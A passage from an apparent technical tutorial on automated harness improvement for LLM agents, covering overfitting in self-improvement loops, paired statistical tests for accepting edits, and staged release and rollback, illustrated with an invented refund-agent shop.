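Two failures belong to the same group only if all three parts match. Suppose two of the refund agent's runs end with no payment in the records. In one, the agent stopped after a timeout. In the other, it repeated an invalid request until it ran out of steps. The grader rejects both for the same reason, but they need different repairs, so the system puts them in different groups. It places large groups that an edit could plausibly fix at the top of the list.

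The proposer receives these groups, the parts of the harness it may edit, examples of behaviour worth keeping and a summary of earlier edits, but not the raw logs. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding about summaries, but the summaries here come from many failures grouped by cause, and the proposer starts from a very basic harness whose faults are easier to find. Since the two systems used different models and tasks, their results can't show which kind of evidence works better.

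The model then writes several competing edits. Each must address a different failure pattern, change a different part or try a different idea. Each should also change only what it needs to, because small edits make it easier to see which change caused a result. A large patch might contain one useful change and two harmful ones, and the developers would have to accept or reject all three together.

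The system tests each edit separately on the development tasks and on a second set that the proposer never sees. It accepts an edit that improves the score on either set without lowering it on the other. If several compatible edits pass, it merges them into the next harness.

The published algorithm adopts the merged version without testing it first, and measures it only at the start of the next round. This is a weakness because edits that work separately can conflict. In the invented shop, one edit might make the agent read the whole refund policy before every payment, and another might stop it after ten tool calls. With both edits, the agent could run out of calls before it pays.

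One accepted edit, for the model MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench, switched on a limit that was present in the starting harness but disabled. In shortened form:

```python
# Before
{"enabled": False, "max_total_tool_messages": None}

# After
{"enabled": True, "max_total_tool_messages": 50}
```

After 50 tool messages, the harness sends the model a message saying that it seems to be stuck and should stop repeating itself, sum up what it has found, take the smallest remaining step and run one check. The advice is text, but code determines when the model receives it. The original prompt already included an instruction not to retry failed actions blindly, but that had not been enough.

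The other edits kept for MiniMax added instructions to create the required output file early and to use the right format for structured content. In a task that required counting the tokens in a dataset, the agent with the starting harness explored the data at length and finished without writing an answer. With the edited harness, it wrote the answer file and read it back before stopping.

The table shows the pass rates before and after the loop, with two attempts at each task. The proposer never sees the validation tasks.

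| Benchmark | Model | Development tasks | Validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5% to 58.2% | 34.8% to 40.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1% to 42.5% | 18.2% to 39.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 53.7% to 58.2% | 48.5% to 50.0% |
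| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7% to 62.8% | 45.6% to 55.0% |
| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0% to 60.0% | 20.0% to 44.4% |
| | GLM-5 | 47.8% to 92.2% | 41.1% to 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call the last column "held-out", but the loop used those tasks to decide which edits to keep. They are therefore a validation set, and the experiment has no test set. Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that all 18 scores rose, which is less impressive given that the loop rejects any edit that lowers either score.

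Some of the gains are based on few attempts. MiniMax's rise from 40.5% to 61.9% on Terminal-Bench is a change from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts, on only 21 tasks. GLM-5's gain on the SWE-bench validation tasks is one extra success in 66.

The largest gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld, where successes rose from 74 to 140 in 180 attempts, too big a rise to be explained by chance. The model had often read only the first page of a list of records before changing them. The new harness included an instruction to fetch every page, which would help any agent that works with long lists. It also included an instruction to leave the final answer empty when a task asks only for an action. This seems to be a convention of the benchmark, so the instruction would help on every AppWorld task but perhaps nowhere else.

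### Overfitting

A harness overfits when its edits suit the tasks used to choose them but not other tasks. Each round of a search keeps any edit that raised the score. The edit may add a generally useful mechanism, add a rule that fits only a few tasks, or have raised the score by luck, and you can't tell which from the score alone. All three kinds of edit build up over the rounds.

In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent improve a harness on tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, then tested the harness on three other benchmarks of professional work that the coding agent had never used. An unrestricted search raised the Harvey score by 3.4 points but the average on the other benchmarks by only 0.6. The agent also used more than twice as many tokens.

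Their remedy borrows from regularisation, a set of methods in statistics that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, restricts both what the proposer can write and what the system accepts:

- The number of edits that the proposer can combine in one candidate shrinks as the search goes on. The system also steers the proposer towards ideas that it hasn't tried.
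- A model acting as critic rejects edits that are specific to the benchmark before they receive a score.
- A gain has to be larger than the normal variation between runs.
- A candidate that uses more tokens has to earn them with a better score.
- The system removes parts of the harness that repeatedly fail to help.

In the refund agent, the critic should reject a rule that mentions one brand of kettle. Pruning would remove an old workaround for a payment tool the shop has since repaired. It would also limit the kind of growth that Chakrabarti found in instruction files.

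The table shows the results when Xia and colleagues removed the restrictions in turn. The second column covers the tasks that guided the search, the third covers other Harvey tasks, and the fourth gives the average of the three unseen benchmarks.

| Version | Tasks used in the search | Other Harvey tasks | Unseen benchmarks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
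| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Restrictions on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| All restrictions | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The four edited harnesses ranked in exactly the reverse order on the unseen benchmarks as on the search tasks. A developer who chose by search score would have picked the one that did worst on the unseen benchmarks. The other Harvey tasks would not have helped much either, because all four harnesses scored within half a point of each other there. New tasks from the same benchmark can reveal rules that fit only single tasks, but they share the benchmark's format and conventions. This is also a reason for caution about Self-Harness, whose validation tasks came from the same benchmarks as its development tasks.

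Xia and colleagues, who designed a rival system, ran Meta-Harness and AHE on the same tasks. Meta-Harness gained 3.6 points on the search tasks but only 0.9 on the unseen benchmarks, where AHE finished slightly below the starting harness. Independent tests might be more favorable to both. But in Lin and colleagues' own tests, AHE's final harness solved just two more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified than the starting one, although it used 12% fewer tokens. It carried over better to other models on Terminal-Bench, where three of them gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points.

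RRSI reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. Its largest gain on the tasks used to evolve the harness was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, although that benchmark's flawed tests, described earlier, may have left little room for improvement. RRSI's largest gain on an unseen benchmark was 4.7 points, on JobBench, one of the three used in the Harvey experiment.

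A model grades the answers in Harvey LAB and in at least two of the unseen benchmarks, so a harness might also score higher by producing answers in a style that the grader rates highly. Xia and colleagues therefore tested RRSI on engineering designs that simulations accept or reject, and found gains there too.

How much overfitting matters depends on where the agent will work. For a refund agent that serves a single shop, a rule that fits the shop's own conventions is useful even if it would fail elsewhere. The risk is that a rule fits the shop's past conversations too closely to work on future ones.

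AutoSaddler controls overfitting through its choice of tasks. It uses a development set for validation, to choose the winning harness. On SWE-Bench Pro, the training tasks came from one software project, the development tasks from two others and the test tasks from another three. In this stricter test, AutoSaddler raised the score from 37.3% to 46.9%. It gained ten points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is four tasks out of 40. On GAIA2 it gained nine points, but when Park and colleagues repeated the whole search there, the gain was only 5.6 points, so a single search can misrepresent how well a method works.

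The system needed its separate development set and a step that compares traces from before and after each edit and records what broke. Without these two checks, the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 50.6%, below the starting harness's score. The unchecked version fixed about as many tasks but broke more. In one round, it added a tool for sending progress messages and redirected the agent's ordinary message tool to it. The failure rate then rose from 8% to 22% on development tasks that the starting harness had passed. The full system proposed a similarly broad edit in its fourth round but blocked it.

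*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* describes SkillEvoReg, which hides random instructions while the agent works on a training task and bases the next revision on the result. This resembles dropout, which switches off random units while a neural network trains so that the network doesn't come to depend on particular combinations of them.

Another approach is to limit each edit to one part of the harness. Shah and Kathrotia describe ModularRSI, a system from September 2026 that divides the harness into five modules: the control loop, the tools, the formatting of tool results, the management of context and the final checks. It compares passing and failing runs by the same model on the same task, and writes a patch for one module at a time. It tests each patch separately, then merges them, with a step for resolving conflicts. In Shah and Kathrotia's own experiments on SWE-bench Lite,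 a smaller set of software bugs, editing by module did better than rewriting the prompt or the whole harness, and used a fraction of the tokens.

Keeping the edits separate makes it easier to trace a regression to its cause, but some faults involve two modules. In the invented shop, a patch might make the lookup tool return the currency, but the routine that shortens tool results might then remove it. The patch would appear to do nothing when tested alone, so the system would reject a correct repair.

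## Testing whether a proposed change helps

In the invented shop, the developers test Fix A (a new sentence in the prompt) and Fix B (a refund tool that works only after the agent has looked up the order) on the 200 validation tasks. The current agent passes 150 tasks, and with either fix it passes 160. The totals alone don't show whether the ten extra passes come from a better agent or from luck.

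### Why the same agent gets different scores

A language model usually chooses each token at random from several likely ones, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ from the first sentence onward. In customer-service tests, the simulated customer varies too. Developers can turn off the random choice, but *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), a study of rules for accepting changes, still found differences between repeated runs.

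If an agent passes each of $n$ tasks with probability $p$, and the tasks are independent, the number of passes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 200 tasks and a 75% chance on each, that is about six tasks. The difference between two runs has a larger standard deviation, about nine tasks, because both runs vary. Two runs of an unchanged agent would therefore differ by ten or more tasks about 27% of the time. Assuming the same probability for every task gives the largest variation for a given average pass rate. Real suites vary less because they contain many tasks that the agent almost always passes or almost always fails.

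Judging changes on too few rollouts can leave an agent worse than when it started. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent repeatedly revised a coding agent's harness. With five rollouts per round, the final harness scored 47%, compared with 51% for the baseline. More rollouts don't help if the results aren't used to reject bad revisions. With 100 rollouts per round and every revision accepted, success on the training tasks rose from 42% to 47%, then fell to 34% by the eighth round.

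### Comparing versions task by task

Results vary partly because some tasks are easier than others. Developers can remove this source of variation by running both versions of the agent on the same tasks and comparing the results one task at a time. The results below are invented.

| Result on the 200 tasks | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 138 | 146 |
| Only the new version passes (fixed) | 22 | 14 |
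| Only the old version passes (broken) | 12 | 4 |
| Both versions fail | 28 | 36 |

Tasks with the same result in both versions don't help to decide which is better, so the *sign test* uses only those that changed. If a change made no difference, each of these tasks would be as likely to improve as to get worse, like the toss of a coin. For $w$ fixed tasks out of $m$ that changed, the probability of a result at least this uneven in either direction is

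$$
p = 2\sum_{k=w}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m}
$$

Fix B changed the outcomes of 18 tasks and improved 14 of them, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Fix A changed 34 outcomes and improved 22, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. Statisticians call this version of the sign test the exact McNemar test. A p-value of 0.03 means that a useless change would produce a result at least this uneven about 3% of the time, not that Fix B has a 3% chance of being useless.

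Both fixes gained ten tasks, but the evidence for B is stronger because B changed the outcomes of fewer tasks. If a fix has no effect, the net gain still varies by chance, typically by about the square root of the number of tasks whose outcomes changed. That is 5.8 tasks for A and 4.2 for B, so a gain of ten is less likely to arise by chance for B. Comparing only the totals (150 against 160) gives the same p-value for both, about 0.23.

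Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built the acceptance test in their system, SAGE, around this kind of comparison. The test can give a broken task more weight than a fixed one. If each broken task counts as much as $\lambda$ fixed ones, a candidate that fixes $w$ tasks and breaks $\ell$ must satisfy $w - \lambda\ell > 0$. The test then checks whether the share of changed tasks that improved is reliably above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, instead of one half. SAGE also limits the share of previously solved tasks that a candidate may break.

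Suppose the shop sets $\lambda$ at 2 because customers are likely to complain if they lose a refund the old agent would have paid. Fix A then scores 22 − 24 = −2 and fails immediately. Fix B scores 14 − 8 = 6, but its one-sided p rises to about 0.23, so it fails too. The shop would need more evidence to accept either fix under this rule.

### How often a useless change passes

Self-Harness accepts any edit that raises the number of passes on the development or validation tasks without lowering it on the other set. It doesn't use a significance test or account for how many tasks an edit breaks. It would accept both A and B if neither fix lowered the number of passes on the development tasks.

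To see how well the rule filters out luck, suppose an edit has no effect at all. Let $t$ be the chance that the old and new versions get the same number of passes on one set of tasks. Otherwise the new version is equally likely to do better or worse, so its chance of not losing ground is

$$
t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}
$$

If the two sets are independent and have the same $t$, the chance of not losing ground on either is the square of this. That includes the case where both sets tie, which the rule rejects because nothing has improved. The chance that a useless edit passes is therefore

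$$
\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^2 - t^2
$$

With $t = 0.1$, this is 0.3025 − 0.01, or about 29%. The result never exceeds one third for any value of $t$. The same formula was derived by So and colleagues, who tested a single-run version of the rule by comparing harnesses with exact copies of themselves. The rule accepted 32% of the copies. A simpler rule, which accepts any rise in the total, accepted 40%, and a one-sided paired test accepted 1.3%.

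In Self-Harness, Zhang and colleagues ran each candidate twice and added up the passes. Repeating the runs makes harmful edits easier to reject but does little to screen out useless ones, which are as likely to come out ahead after two runs as after one. As the number of runs grows, exact ties become rarer and the false acceptance rate for useless edits approaches 25% rather than zero. Zhang and colleagues write that higher-stakes changes would require a stronger test.

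### Repeated runs and a required margin

Extra runs become much more useful when developers also require a minimum gain. The table below shows a hypothetical calculation for a rule based on the total number of passes. It assumes the current agent has a 75% chance of passing each of the 200 tasks and a better version has an 80% chance. With four runs, the rule uses the average number of passes per run.

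| Rule | A useless change passes | A real five-point gain passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each version, any gain | 48% | 87% |
| One run, gain of at least 10 tasks | 14% | 52% |
| Four runs, any gain | 49% | 99% |
| Four runs, gain of at least 5 tasks | 13% | 89% |
| Four runs, gain of at least 10 tasks | 1% | 51% |

Testing a change with four runs and a margin of five tasks accepts about a quarter as many useless changes as testing it with one run and no margin, and slightly more good ones. It requires 1,600 rollouts instead of 400. A margin as large as the expected gain is a poor choice because a real improvement of that size would fail the test about half the time.

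Paired tests can also reject good changes. If Fix B really fixes 7% of tasks and breaks 2%, a new run on 200 tasks would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 60% of the time. The problem is worse with fewer tasks. For 40 tasks, So and colleagues estimated that a paired test would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of cases, while a rule that accepts any gain would keep it in 96%.

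Researchers disagree about whether stricter tests produce better final agents. Wang and colleagues used SAGE to accept or reject edits to a written guide that the agent follows. Across four models and five benchmarks, SAGE produced a higher final score than the any-gain rule in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.7 points. But Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably beat the any-gain rule over a whole search. When the agent's job was to sort questions by type, a paired test with 16 tasks reduced the improvement by 7 to 12 points.

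The difference may depend on how good the proposed edits are. Hu and Tang started from one-sentence prompts, and on the question-sorting task at least 75% of the first rewrites were real improvements, so requiring proof meant rejecting good edits. In the SAGE experiments, edits accepted under the any-gain rule broke up to 46% of the tasks that the agent had already solved, so a strict rule could prevent more damage. The invented refund agent is more like the SAGE case because it already succeeds in 88% of conversations and handles money.

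### The best of many candidates

So far, the calculations have treated each fix as the only candidate. Suppose a coding agent instead writes 20 candidates for the shop, all of them useless, so each still has a 75% chance on each of the 200 tasks. The developers run them all and keep the one with the highest score. The expected score of the best of $K$ such candidates is approximately

$$
p + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
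$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is about 1.87, so the expected best score is 0.75 + 1.87 × 0.031, or about 81%. That is higher than the score of either fix. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes 160 or more tasks is about 71%. A score of 80% is therefore much less impressive from the best of 20 candidates than from the only one.

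This *selection bias*, also called the winner's curse, affects good candidates too. The candidate with the highest score is usually both better and luckier than average, and its luck won't carry over to new tasks.

Hu and Tang measured the effect by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds, with four candidates in each round. The system chose among candidates by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, and the researchers checked the results on 600 others. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the fixed set had 16 tasks, and one to five points too high when it had 256.

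The same bias appeared in GEPA, the prompt optimiser. On a set of bank customers' questions, GEPA gained 18.8 points on its 16 validation tasks but only 1.2 points on new questions. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published GEPA results on separate test sets, so those results don't have this bias.

### Reusing the validation set

A proposer can overfit the validation tasks without reading them. Each decision to keep or reject a candidate gives it a little information about which wordings happen to suit those 200 tasks. Later candidates build on the ones that were kept, so the harness gradually adapts to those tasks even if no edit mentions them. After enough rounds, a rising validation score is weak evidence that the agent will do better with new customers.

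If the current version was chosen partly because of lucky runs, a better candidate may lose to its old score. Running both versions again replaces that score, but it doesn't remove any adaptation to the tasks.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares the process to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and publishes whichever look significant. In one experiment, small Qwen models revised their prompts for school-level mathematics problems when little or no real improvement was available. The any-gain rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per search, and 72–100% of these did not help on a larger set of new problems. The smallest model's score fell by about five points.

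The simplest remedy is a fresh test set that developers don't use to choose the candidate. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on just 64 unused tasks removed the average bias, but the typical error in a single estimate was still about six points. The invented shop's 100 test tasks would likewise give an unbiased estimate, but not a very precise one.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when testing more candidates. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each would need a p below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. A candidate that changed the results of 18 tasks would then have to fix at least 16 and break no more than two. Even if A and B were the only candidates, the threshold would be 0.025, and Fix B's p of 0.031 would narrowly miss it. ZayxShawn points out that developers often don't know in advance how many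 candidates they will test, and that the correction can lead them to reject real improvements.

ZayxShawn's method, also called PACE, treats the comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the changed tasks one by one, raising the stake by 50% each time the new version wins and cutting it by 50% each time the new version loses. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. A candidate that wins the first eight changed tasks passes immediately, since $1.5^8$ is about 26. After all 200 tasks, the stake is 1.8 for the invented Fix A and 18.2 for Fix B. Depending on the order of the tasks, Fix B might have passed earlier or not at all.

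This method lets developers stop early without raising the false acceptance rate, and in one experiment it used 18% fewer evaluations than the any-gain rule. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a search that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that such guarantees assume a single candidate, chosen in advance and tested on fresh tasks. Developers lose the guarantee if they first pick the best of several candidates or reuse the tasks.

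With a *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, the protected tasks can be used for many more decisions because each test reveals very little about them. A program compares a candidate's score on the development tasks with its score on the protected tasks. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the protected score with random noise added. Otherwise, it returns only the development score. The noise makes small gains harder to detect, so the method suits sets much larger than the shop's 200 tasks.

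### Conditions that a higher average cannot override

As explained earlier, a change can raise the suite score but cause more failures in live conversations, because old failures are overrepresented in the suite. Suppose that Fix A broke ten tasks that had gone well in live use, along with two old failures that the current agent now passes. Fix B broke three of the first kind and one of the second, and everything that either fix repaired was an old failure. With the weights used earlier, the estimated live success rates are:

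- current agent: 88.7%
- Fix A: 86.4%
- Fix B: 89.4%

Fix A raised the suite score by five points but would probably cause about 23 more failures per 1,000 live conversations. Fix B would prevent about seven. Both estimates are rough because they depend on only a few previously successful cases that the fixes broke.

Even a correctly weighted average treats all failures alike, so developers need separate limits for the results that they aren't willing to trade. The invented shop might use these:

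| Condition | Limit | How the shop checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | No refund to the wrong customer | Payment records from every run |
| Permissions | No new tools and no payment above $100 without approval | A script compares the old and new tool policies |
| Wrong refusals | No more than five new refusals of refunds the shop owes | Payment records from the 200 tasks |
| Cost | No more than 10% extra tokens per conversation | Usage logs |

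A candidate has to meet every limit, whatever its pass rate. For example, removing the approval step for large refunds might raise the pass rate because customers would no longer wait for staff, but the change would fail the permissions check. Suppose the payment records show that Fix A starts refusing nine refunds that the shop owes, and Fix B starts refusing three. Fix A is rejected because it exceeds the limit on wrongly refused refunds, while Fix B stays within it.

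Limits on rare errors are hard to verify by testing. If the agent makes no payments to the wrong customer in 200 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 15 such payments per 1,000 conversations. It is safer to have the refund tool check in code that the order belongs to the customer, and to use the test to make sure this check still works.

A comparison between versions can also include cost. Shah and Kathrotia describe SoL-Pi, which keeps an edit only if it offers a better combination of success rate and token use than the versions found so far. A version that solves fewer tasks can therefore survive if it uses far fewer tokens. For a refund agent, a fixed limit on cost may be simpler, since a cheaper agent saves little if it wrongly refuses refunds.

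### Showing that a change does little harm

Developers sometimes want a change for reasons other than a higher pass rate. Fix B guarantees that the agent looks up an order before it pays, which the shop may value even if the number of successful conversations stays the same. The shop then has to show that the new version isn't much worse than the old one.

Statisticians use a *non-inferiority* test to check that a change doesn't do too much harm. The developers first decide how large a loss they would accept, then release the change only if the data rule out a bigger loss with reasonable confidence. A large p-value from an ordinary significance test doesn't show that the change is harmless, because there may have been too few tasks to detect the harm.

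Suppose the shop sets this margin at three points of live success. Fix B's estimated effect is a gain of 0.7 points, and a rough calculation puts the lower end of its range at a loss of about 1.4 points. That loss is within the margin, so Fix B passes, even though the data don't show that it improves live success. The lower end for Fix A is a loss of nearly six points, so it fails. A margin of one point would be more reassuring, but a change with no effect on success would typically have to be tested on more than four times as many tasks to pass. The shop has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that lets its favourite fix pass.

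Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a similar rule with separate requirements for failures and successes. Let $Z$ be the current failure rate, $\lambda$ the minimum gain from tasks that used to fail, measured as a share of all tasks, and $\delta$ the largest average change allowed on tasks that used to succeed. Here $\lambda$ has a different meaning from the one in SAGE. The new version is better overall if

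$$
\lambda > (1-Z)\,\delta
$$

In the invented shop, $Z$ is 12%. If the shop allows an average change of two points on conversations that used to succeed, the gain must exceed 0.88 × 2, or about 1.8 points, which means a fix would have to repair about 15% of current failures. Cai and colleagues also add allowances for estimation error, so the required gain is larger with fewer test tasks.

Their rule is cautious because it counts every permitted change on those tasks as a possible loss, including changes that make the agent better. As an agent improves, its remaining gains may be too small to pass the rule. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative that measures each candidate's actual losses. With either approach, smaller gains can take more and more evaluation to confirm as the agent nears a perfect score.

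### Cheap checks first

Running every candidate four times on every validation task would be expensive. If the shop had 20 candidates, it would need 16,000 rollouts, not counting those for the current agent. It can save most of this by testing in stages:

1. A script checks that the code runs and that the edit doesn't touch the grader or widen the agent's permissions. This takes no model calls.
2. The developers run each remaining candidate on 20 development tasks, including some failures that it should fix.
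3. Candidates that do reasonably well go through the full validation set four times.
4. The developers choose one and run it once on the test set.

If five of the 20 candidates reach the third stage, the first three stages take at most 4,400 rollouts. The second stage should be easy to pass, because 20 tasks are too few to distinguish a good candidate from an average one. Its main purpose is to catch candidates that fail completely.

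Shah and Kathrotia describe another low-effort check in HarnessBank, a system that recombines earlier harness edits. The system records whether the new code ran during the tests. If it never ran, the edit can't have caused any improvement. In the shop, this would apply to a repair for currency errors that the developers had tested only on orders in dollars.

A narrow early test can't replace the full suite, however. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robot whose software had a special routine for microwaves. A revision extended the routine to every fixture and passed a paired check, but in the next full evaluation, the robot succeeded 79 fewer times on tasks that involved putting an object on a stove. Undoing the revision restored those successes.

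In the invented shop, Fix B reaches the last stage. It fixes six of the 100 test tasks and breaks two. This is consistent with the validation results, but with only eight changed tasks, the p-value is about 0.29, so the test set adds little evidence by itself. Fix B meets the shop's limits and probably does no serious harm, which is enough to justify a trial with a small share of real customers.

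## Releasing a change and taking it back

In the invented shop, Fix B (the refund tool that works only after the agent has looked up the order) has passed its offline tests. Those tests used copied records and simulated customers, so the developers don't yet know how the new version will do with real customers. They can limit the risk by releasing it in steps, giving it more freedom at each step.

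### The steps to a full release

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends five steps, in order, for releasing agents in safety-critical systems: offline tests, replay of past data, running beside the live system, a limited release and a full release. The table adds human review and leaves out the offline tests, which the shop has already run.

| Step | What happens | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
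|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A developer reads the change and its test results | Wider permissions, a misread policy, a rule that fits only one test | How the model will react to the change |
| Replay | The new version receives recent logged conversations | Crashes and changed decisions | What would have happened after a changed decision |
| Shadow run | The new version receives live conversations but cannot act | Trouble with current data, slow replies, higher costs | How customers respond to its replies |
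| Canary | The new version serves a small share of customers | Frequent failures in real use | Rare failures and small changes in the failure rate |
| Full release | The new version serves everyone | Rare failures and seasonal problems | Whether the old version would have done better |

A reviewer reading the code might notice that Fix B doesn't count a search by email address as a lookup, but would find it much harder to predict what the model will do when the tool refuses a payment. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation to put an independent review after the canary, when reviewers can also see results from real use.

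### Why replay breaks down

Like the recorded tests described earlier, a replay can't supply a customer's reply to something the old agent never wrote. Suppose the logged agent paid a refund at the third step and the customer wrote "thanks". With Fix B, the tool refuses the payment and the agent asks for the order number, so the rest of the recording no longer applies.

If the new version has a 95% chance of matching the logged action at each step, only about 60% of ten-step conversations will follow the log to the end ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The change made no difference in those conversations, so their success rate is almost useless for judging whether it helps.

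Developers can learn more from a replay by comparing one decision at a time. Before each step, they restore the logged history, have the new version choose its next action and record whether it differs from the old one. In the shop, this comparison would show how often the new version declines a refund that the old one paid, and a person could read those cases. It wouldn't show whether the customer got the right result in the end.

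Replay works best for parts of the harness that don't affect their own later inputs. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents design and test recommendation models, and which also repairs its own tools and instructions. In one case, a missing software library stopped a training run, but the program that classifies errors labeled this a fault in the model's code. Because the correct label was known, the system could replay archived errors through the repaired classifier and check that it now labeled this kind of error correctly and still labeled the others correctly. For a change to written instructions, the system generates new outputs with both versions, because rechecking an old output can't show whether the new instructions would produce a better one.

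A shadow run tests the new version on live conversations instead of old logs. The new version records what it would have done while the current version serves the customer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in medicine, where it lets developers check accuracy without risk to patients. In the shop, a shadow run would reveal a problem with a lookup tool that had changed the week before. But the customer is replying to the current version, so the developers can still judge only one decision at a time. They also have to block the new version from making payments and pay to run both agents.

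The shop could also let the new version talk to customers but require staff to approve each refund. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests either a shadow run or required approval for agents that change records. With approval, the developers can see whole conversations, including how customers react. But approval offers little protection unless staff check each refund properly.

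### How large the live trial has to be

Published advice on canaries is fairly consistent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1–5% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours. These figures suit services with a lot of traffic. If the invented shop handles 1,000 conversations a month, 5–10% of two days' traffic is only three to seven conversations.

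To work out how many it needs, the shop first has to choose the smallest rise in failures that it wants to detect. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of conversations needed per version is approximately

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}
$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, so the trial would miss a real difference of this size one time in five. Detecting a rise from 12% to 15% therefore takes about 2,000 conversations per version. The table gives other cases, assuming the shop splits its traffic evenly.

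| Change in the failure rate | Conversations per version | Time at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12% to 20% | 330 | 3 weeks |
| 12% to 18% | 550 | 5 weeks |
| 12% to 15% | 2,000 | 4 months |
| 11.3% to 10.6% | 31,000 | 5 years |

The last row shows the improvement that the offline tests suggested for Fix B. The shop can't realistically confirm it in live use, so the trial is mainly a check for harm. Giving the new version to fewer customers limits any harm but makes the trial much longer. With 5% of customers on the new version, detecting a rise to 15% would take nearly two years.

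The shop should assign each customer, not each conversation, to a version. Otherwise, a customer refused by one version could open a second chat and reach the other. Lonkar also warns that cases from the same user aren't independent, so treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The shop should grade both versions the same way and allow the same time for complaints to arrive.

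As with the offline tests, a trial without a severe error doesn't rule such errors out. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ after $n$ conversations, or 0.3% after 1,000. An error that happens on average once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000.

### Stopping as soon as the numbers look good

Suppose the shop plans for 2,000 conversations per version but checks the results after every 100, and the change has no effect. If the developers stop as soon as the new version is ahead, they will release it well over 80% of the time, because one version or the other is always ahead by chance. Requiring a significant result at the 5% level helps, but over 20 checks the chance of at least one falsely significant result still rises to about 25%, and in half of those cases the new version looks better. Stopping when the new version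 is ahead by chance also exaggerates the size of the gain.

The simplest protection is to fix the length of the trial in advance and decide only at the end. Developers who want to stop earlier need a test designed for repeated checks, such as the betting method in PACE. Lonkar also allows fixed operational limits, which are useful for stopping a bad release. The shop could withdraw the new version after any refund to the wrong customer, or if 20 of its first 100 conversations fail.

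The second limit would stop about 1.5% of trials for an agent that fails 12% of the time, about 10% for one that fails 15% of the time, and about 90% for one that fails 25% of the time. A limit like this can therefore catch a serious fault early, but catching a smaller one still requires the full trial.

Lonkar also recommends that an agent not change itself during a canary, because the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests. In the shop, this would mean keeping the agent's memory fixed during the trial, or at least keeping new notes out of later conversations.

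### One version for the whole agent

Restoring an earlier agent requires more than a saved copy of its prompt. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* includes the tools, permissions, approval policies and software environment in the release. The model and the memory belong there too. If a provider updates a model without changing its name, the refund agent could start failing in new ways even though the shop changed nothing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that every trace record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy.

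A new model should go through the same tests as any other change. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes running the full evaluation suite before each change of model. *AURA* (2026), a paper on agents that diagnose problems in recommender systems, treats prompts as versioned files and checks them against past results before a model upgrade. For memory, *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system that keeps long-term knowledge in versioned files, so developers can test that knowledge and restore an earlier copy.

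Each change should also leave a record. Lonkar's list includes identifiers for the old and new versions, the dates and size of the trial, the measurements, any alerts, and the reason for a rollback. AURA adds a named person who is responsible for the change. In the invented shop, the record for Fix B might look like this:

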